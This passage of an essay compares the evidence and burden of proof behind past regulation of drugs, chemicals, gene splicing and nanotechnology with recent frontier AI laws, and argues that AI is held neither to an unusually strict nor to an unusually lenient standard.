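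That summer the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held its own hearings on a P3 laboratory Harvard planned to build. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, turned a question of research policy into one of public health. He recalled waking as a boy to find millions of dead fish in the Charles River, and asked whether the work belonged in one of the country's most crowded cities. A group of left-wing scientists warned that the laboratory's exhaust would blow towards a daycare centre. These objections raised a fair question that the scientists at Asilomar had not put to the public, about who would bear the risk of a leak, though they did not measure the danger of an altered bacterium.

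The city council imposed a three-month moratorium and appointed a board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor. The board's members wanted proof that the research was safe "beyond all reasonable doubt", the standard for a criminal conviction. No new technology could meet that standard if it were applied literally. The board applied it more flexibly, and in January 1977 it recommended letting the work proceed under stricter rules than the federal ones.

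About 90 communities in the Boston area had their own rules by 2024, and the area had become the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. Scheffler argues that the rules helped, because investors valued a settled local agreement about what a company could do. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would have attracted companies anyway, so the cluster doesn't prove that the rules helped. But it is evidence against predictions that strict local rules will send an industry elsewhere, like the one the California Chamber of Commerce's lobbyist made about SB 1047.

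### Why the federal bills of 1977 failed

In 1977, Congress considered national rules for recombinant DNA research. The hearings in the House Subcommittee on Health and the Environment's *Bills H.R. 4759, H.R. 3191 and H.R. 4232* (1977) opened on March 17, with the director of the NIH as the first witness. A science subcommittee held 12 days of hearings between March and September, according to the title page of the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977). Much of the evidence of danger was conjecture. One document printed with those hearings warned of bacteria "churning out insulin in our guts" and suggested collecting more pancreases from slaughtered pigs instead.

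Kennedy's bill would have set up a national commission to regulate the research, but the evidence changed while the bill was advancing. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who had attended Asilomar and supported the pause, concluded that experiments with K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, were harmless, according to the National Library of Medicine. Researchers had grown K-12 in laboratories for decades, and it survived poorly in the human gut. Curtiss set out his evidence in an April letter to the director of the NIH and circulated many copies. In June, 137 scientists at a research conference signed a letter to Congress against Kennedy's bill, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an opinion article hostile to regulation. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, noted the irony that the bills were moving forward just as some of the people who had first raised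 the alarm decided the work was safe. Kennedy abandoned his bill that autumn, and Congress enacted none of the others.

The new findings were one reason Congress dropped the bills. Another was hard lobbying by scientists, who feared, among other things, that a federal law would let cities and states impose harsher limits. Curtiss also criticised the bills' definitions of recombinant DNA. The NIH guidelines made the bills easier to drop, since members knew that most academic work would still have some controls. The evidence on K-12 could not show whether every organism that the bills would have covered was safe.

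Scientists who wanted to continue their research had an interest in finding it safe. They were still unusually credible because they had raised the alarm three years earlier, when doing so was against their interest, and because other laboratories could check whether the K-12 strain of E. coli survived in the gut.

A breach of the guidelines could have revived the bills. In November 1977 Senator Adlai Stevenson III questioned scientists from the University of California, San Francisco, where a laboratory had copied the insulin gene using a DNA carrier that the NIH had not certified. The researchers had destroyed the copies and started again with another carrier. The episode showed that self-regulation could fail, but nobody was hurt, and Congress passed no law.

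Bommasani and colleagues drew on tobacco, energy and the internet, but left out cases like gene splicing, in which a feared harm did not appear. Precautions may have helped. But no disaster followed when the NIH later relaxed its guidelines, which suggests that the scientists had overestimated the danger in 1974.

### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials and devices on a scale of billionths of a metre. Some people feared that tiny machines would copy themselves until they consumed the living world, though nobody had built such a machine. A more ordinary fear was that particles this small could enter the body in ways that larger particles of the same substance do not, and toxicologists had done little work on them.

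Congress responded by funding research. The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which President Bush signed in December 2003, authorised about $3.7 billion over four years. Because the act restricted nothing, it needed no standard of proof. It directed officials to consider social and environmental concerns, including the use of nanotechnology to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity", and called for a study that would cover self-replicating machines. This was a sensible response to the fear of such machines, because research was cheap and nobody was close to building anything dangerous.

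Companies were already putting nanoparticles into products, and regulators mostly relied on existing law to oversee them. This included the Toxic Substances Control Act, which put the burden of proving risk on the Environmental Protection Agency. In 2008 the agency decided that a nanoscale version of a familiar chemical was not a new chemical if its molecules were the same, so its maker did not have to give 90 days' notice before producing it. Yet particle size can affect toxicity. An experiment published that year found that long carbon nanotubes caused inflammation like that from asbestos fibres when placed in the abdomens of mice.

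The EPA also asked companies to submit safety data voluntarily, but few did. It did not require reporting until 2017, although Berkeley, California, had begun requiring companies to disclose what they knew in 2006. This history suggests that AI developers may not keep publishing risk reports unless the law requires it.

### Is AI held to a different standard?

| Law or proposal | Harm when legislators debated it | Main evidence | Who must produce evidence | When |
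|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, 1962 | Observed | Birth defects from thalidomide | The maker | Before sale |
| Chemicals, 1976 | Observed for some substances | Health studies of known poisons | The EPA; makers if it orders tests | Mostly after sale |
| Gene splicing, NIH guidelines of 1976 | Predicted | Scientists' warnings | Researchers and the NIH | Before an experiment |
| Nanotechnology, 2003 | Predicted | Forecasts and early toxicology | Publicly funded researchers | No fixed time |
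| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Predicted | Expert statements | The developer | Before training and release |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Predicted | Expert statements and the spread of ChatGPT | The developer; the Commission can also evaluate | Before and after release |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act, 2025 | Predicted | Model tests and expert statements | The developer, by its own methods | At release and after incidents |
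| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Predicted, with one serious incident | The attack on Hugging Face | The developer and, for the largest, a licensed evaluator | Throughout a model's life |

People on both sides of the AI debate complain of a double standard, but they do not all mean the same thing. Casper and colleagues disagree with the companies about how much evidence a legislature needs before it acts. Stuart Russell's comparison with sandwich shops is about what a company must do once the legislature has acted.

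Legislators have passed AI laws on less evidence of harm than they had for drugs or chemicals. Congress had evidence of thousands of damaged children when it acted on drugs in 1962, and of well-studied poisons when it acted on chemicals in 1976. California, New York and the European Union imposed binding duties on AI developers without a catastrophe to cite. AI is more fairly compared with gene splicing and nanotechnology, whose harms were also only predicted. Congress responded to both with hearings and bills but no binding safety law, and has so far done much the same with frontier AI. By this comparison, Newsom did not require unusually strong evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, since the gene-splicing bills of 1977 also failed while people argued that the danger was unproven.

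Legislators have acted on weaker evidence about AI than they had about drugs, and the laws they have passed mostly impose lighter duties. SB 53 does not require a developer to prove that its model is safe, or even to provide the 90 days' notice that the maker of a new chemical must give the EPA. But AI developers have heavier duties than the makers of nanomaterials had for most of the 2000s. So the general claim that AI gets special treatment is wrong, whether it means unusually strict or unusually lenient treatment.

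Whether a demand for proof leads to caution or to delay depends on who has to supply the proof. Doubt kept asbestos on the market because the EPA had to prove its case against it, but kept thalidomide off the market because its maker had to satisfy Kelsey. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco quoted by Casper and colleagues, therefore overstated the point when he wrote that a "demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". SB 1047 would have moved AI regulation some way towards the approach used for drugs, while Anthropic's draft bill would put the burden of stopping a model on the government, as the 1976 act did with chemicals.

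### Where the comparison breaks down

A medicine's chemistry stays the same after it passes a trial, but an AI model's abilities may change because users can fine-tune it, connect it to new tools or find better ways of prompting it. A test before release therefore measures only one version of the model under one set of conditions. A drug-style licence for AI would have to lapse when the model or those conditions changed substantially, and the rules would have to define a substantial change.

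Drug regulators also learn about drugs after approving them, when more people take them for longer. But *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* uses several disputed drugs to question whether the FDA will reliably act on new information. If an agency with decades of experience and mandatory reporting struggles to do this, a new AI regulator should not count on being able to correct its early mistakes.

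The reassurance about gene splicing lasted because laboratories kept using the K-12 strain, so findings about it applied to thousands of experiments. AI developers replace their models within months, so a finding that today's model cannot help a novice make a weapon is weak evidence about the next one.

Intent also affects how risk can be estimated. Asbestos fibres injure workers regardless of anyone's intent, and researchers can estimate the risk from exposure and past disease. The risk that someone will use a chatbot to make a weapon depends on how many people want to try, how skilled they are and what else they can obtain. Researchers can test whether a model helps volunteers, but they cannot test it on a representative sample of would-be attackers. Even excellent model tests would therefore leave out part of what an EPA-style calculation requires.

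AI is easier to regulate than chemicals in one respect. In 1976 Congress faced tens of thousands of substances already on the market, and requiring full tests of all of them at once would have overwhelmed the manufacturers and the EPA. The strictest AI duties would fall on a small number of very large companies, most of which already test their models before release. The number of products therefore does not justify leaving the burden of proof with the government.
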